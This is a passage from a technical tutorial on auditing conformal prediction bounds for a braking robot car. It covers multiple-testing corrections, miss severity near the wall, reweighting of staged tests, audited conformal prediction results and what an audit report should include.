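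Testing many regions creates a similar problem even if the engineer chose them all in advance. If the bound has the right coverage in 20 independent groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, leaving 0.25% for each. The same correction applies when the engineer wants to show that the miss rate is below 10% in all 20 groups at once. Each group then needs 57 independent cases without a miss, instead of the 29 needed for one group alone.

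In a safety audit, a false alarm usually leads to some extra testing, but an overlooked weak region can cause a collision. An engineer may therefore follow up every suspicious region from the search and apply the correction only when reporting which ones the second half confirmed.

### Which misses lead to a collision

A miss near the wall can still be harmless. If the car stops 30 cm earlier than predicted, its error exceeds the 18 cm bound, but it is further from the wall than expected. The audit should therefore record the direction of each miss. An overshoot is dangerous only if it exceeds the remaining margin, which for the braking car is the gap between the predicted stopping point and the wall. The following figures use the car's near-wall errors, with a standard deviation of 46 cm:

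| Predicted gap to the wall | Misses of the 18 cm bound | Stops that reach the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 18 cm | 70% | 35% |
| 50 cm | 70% | 14% |
| 76 cm | 70% | 5% |
| 1 m | 70% | 1.5% |

The miss rate is the same in every row, but the danger is more than 20 times as great in the first row as in the last. If half of the 200 audited steps had a gap of 18 cm and half had a gap of 1 m, we would expect the car to hit the wall if it braked in about 36 of the 140 misses.

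For a model that predicts only the next position, the margin should be the distance to the safety boundary, not to the wall. A car that needs 1.1 m to stop and is 1.2 m from the wall is 10 cm from that boundary, so a position error of 15 cm can make a collision unavoidable.

The audit can also grade misses by severity. If the car is still braking at 1 m/s² and would stop 10 cm beyond the wall's surface, it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s, and if it would stop 40 cm beyond, it hits at about 0.9 m/s. The engineer should choose the severity scale before looking at the results, and report the number of misses alongside the severity-weighted figure, because twenty approaches may include no severe collision by luck even when the 140 misses show that the bound is far too narrow.

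### Testing more often near the wall

Ordinary driving provides few dangerous cases, so it makes sense to stage them, for example by driving the car towards a soft foam wall. Suppose 250 of these approaches provide 2,500 fast, near-wall steps, half of the 5,000 test steps. With the same correlation as before, they carry about as much information as 450 independent steps, and the interval for the near-wall miss rate narrows from 53–84% to about 66–74%.

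The total no longer describes everyday driving. It would show a miss rate of about 39%, because half of the steps are dangerous ones. To correct this, the engineer weights each step by its group's share in deployment divided by its share in the test. The weights are 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 for the near-wall steps and 0.96/0.5 = 1.92 for the others, which gives

0.04 × 70% + 0.96 × 7.5% = 10%.

If a new route or controller takes the car to the wall more often, the engineer can reweight the same group miss rates by the new shares. But this corrects only for how often each group occurs, not for the mix of states inside it. If the staged approaches all head straight for the wall and everyday ones arrive at an angle, the measured 70% may be wrong for everyday driving. A foam wall may also reflect laser pulses differently from glass. Reweighting also can't account for a group that the test left out.

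### From an audit to a new bound

The simplest way to handle a confirmed weak region is to give it its own bound. For the braking car's fast near-wall steps, that bound would be 76 cm. If only overshoots matter, 59 cm is enough to limit them to 10%. When the region has no simple description, the classifier's output can define it.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, developed this idea for models that choose among labels. Such a model may have become unreliable for some inputs because conditions have changed since its training. They divide a small set of new labelled cases into two halves. On one half, they train an audit model to predict the probability that the old model's choice is correct. On the other half, they calibrate the prediction sets in one of three ways:

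- They give the old model's chosen label the probability from the audit model, divide the rest among the other labels, and run ordinary split conformal prediction with these new probabilities.
- They calibrate separately for cases above and below one audit threshold, such as 70%.
- They use several thresholds and the regression method of Gibbs and colleagues for overlapping groups.

In a simulated test with five labels, the labels of 10% of the new cases had become harder to predict. The results for 2,000 labelled cases were as follows, where "hard" cases are those in which the old model is right at most half the time:

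| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage, hard cases | Labels per set, hard cases | Labels per set, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 90.0% | 46.5% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Retrained model | 90.1% | 69.7% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Audited probabilities | 90.2% | 86.8% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| One audit threshold | 92.3% | 91.7% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Several audit thresholds | 92.0% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 1.3 |

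After the audit, the sets for the hard cases reflected the model's uncertainty, but a set with four or five of the five labels gives little information. For a safety filter, the equivalent is a margin so wide that the robot has to stop. Stopping is reasonable when the model is unreliable, and the sets for the other cases stayed small. With only 200 labelled cases, the three versions covered between 56% and 74% of the hard cases, because the audit model had too little data to recognise them.

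The method guarantees coverage for cases that the audit model considers hard, which may not be the ones that really are. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues prove that coverage in the truly hard group is at least

1 − α − (1+α) · (share of cases on the wrong side of the threshold) / (share of hard cases).

Judging from the coverage figures, hard cases made up about 18% of this simulation, so misplacing 1% of all cases would lower the guarantee by about 6 points. For a group with 4% of all cases, like the braking car's fast steps near the wall, the same error would lower it by 27.5 points, to 62.5%. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a robot's continuous error bounds, and it would be most sensitive to mistakes in small regions.

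The engineer needs new cases to test whether the new bound has solved the problem. If the engineer sets the near-wall bound at the conformal 90% quantile of the 200 audited errors, it covers 181 of them by construction. Those errors come from only 20 approaches, so coverage in the next 20 could be much lower. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues also use separate data when they choose between an audited and a retrained model. They train both on half of the labelled cases, compare them on an eighth, and calibrate the chosen model on the remaining three-eighths.

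Another reason to collect new drives is that a wider margin near the wall changes where the car goes and how fast. The final test should therefore use the new bound with the controller and filter that the car will have in service.

### What an audit should report

- The intended miss rate, and the versions of the model, controller and filter that produced the test drives.
- For each group, the number of steps, separate approaches and misses, with an interval that allows for dependence.
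- Which groups the engineer fixed in advance, which ones a search found, how many it examined, and what happened when the engineer tested them on other drives.
- How many misses pointed towards the safety boundary, and how many exceeded the remaining margin.
- Each group's share of the test and its expected share in deployment.
- Groups with too few independent cases to support any useful limit, listed as untested and not as safe.
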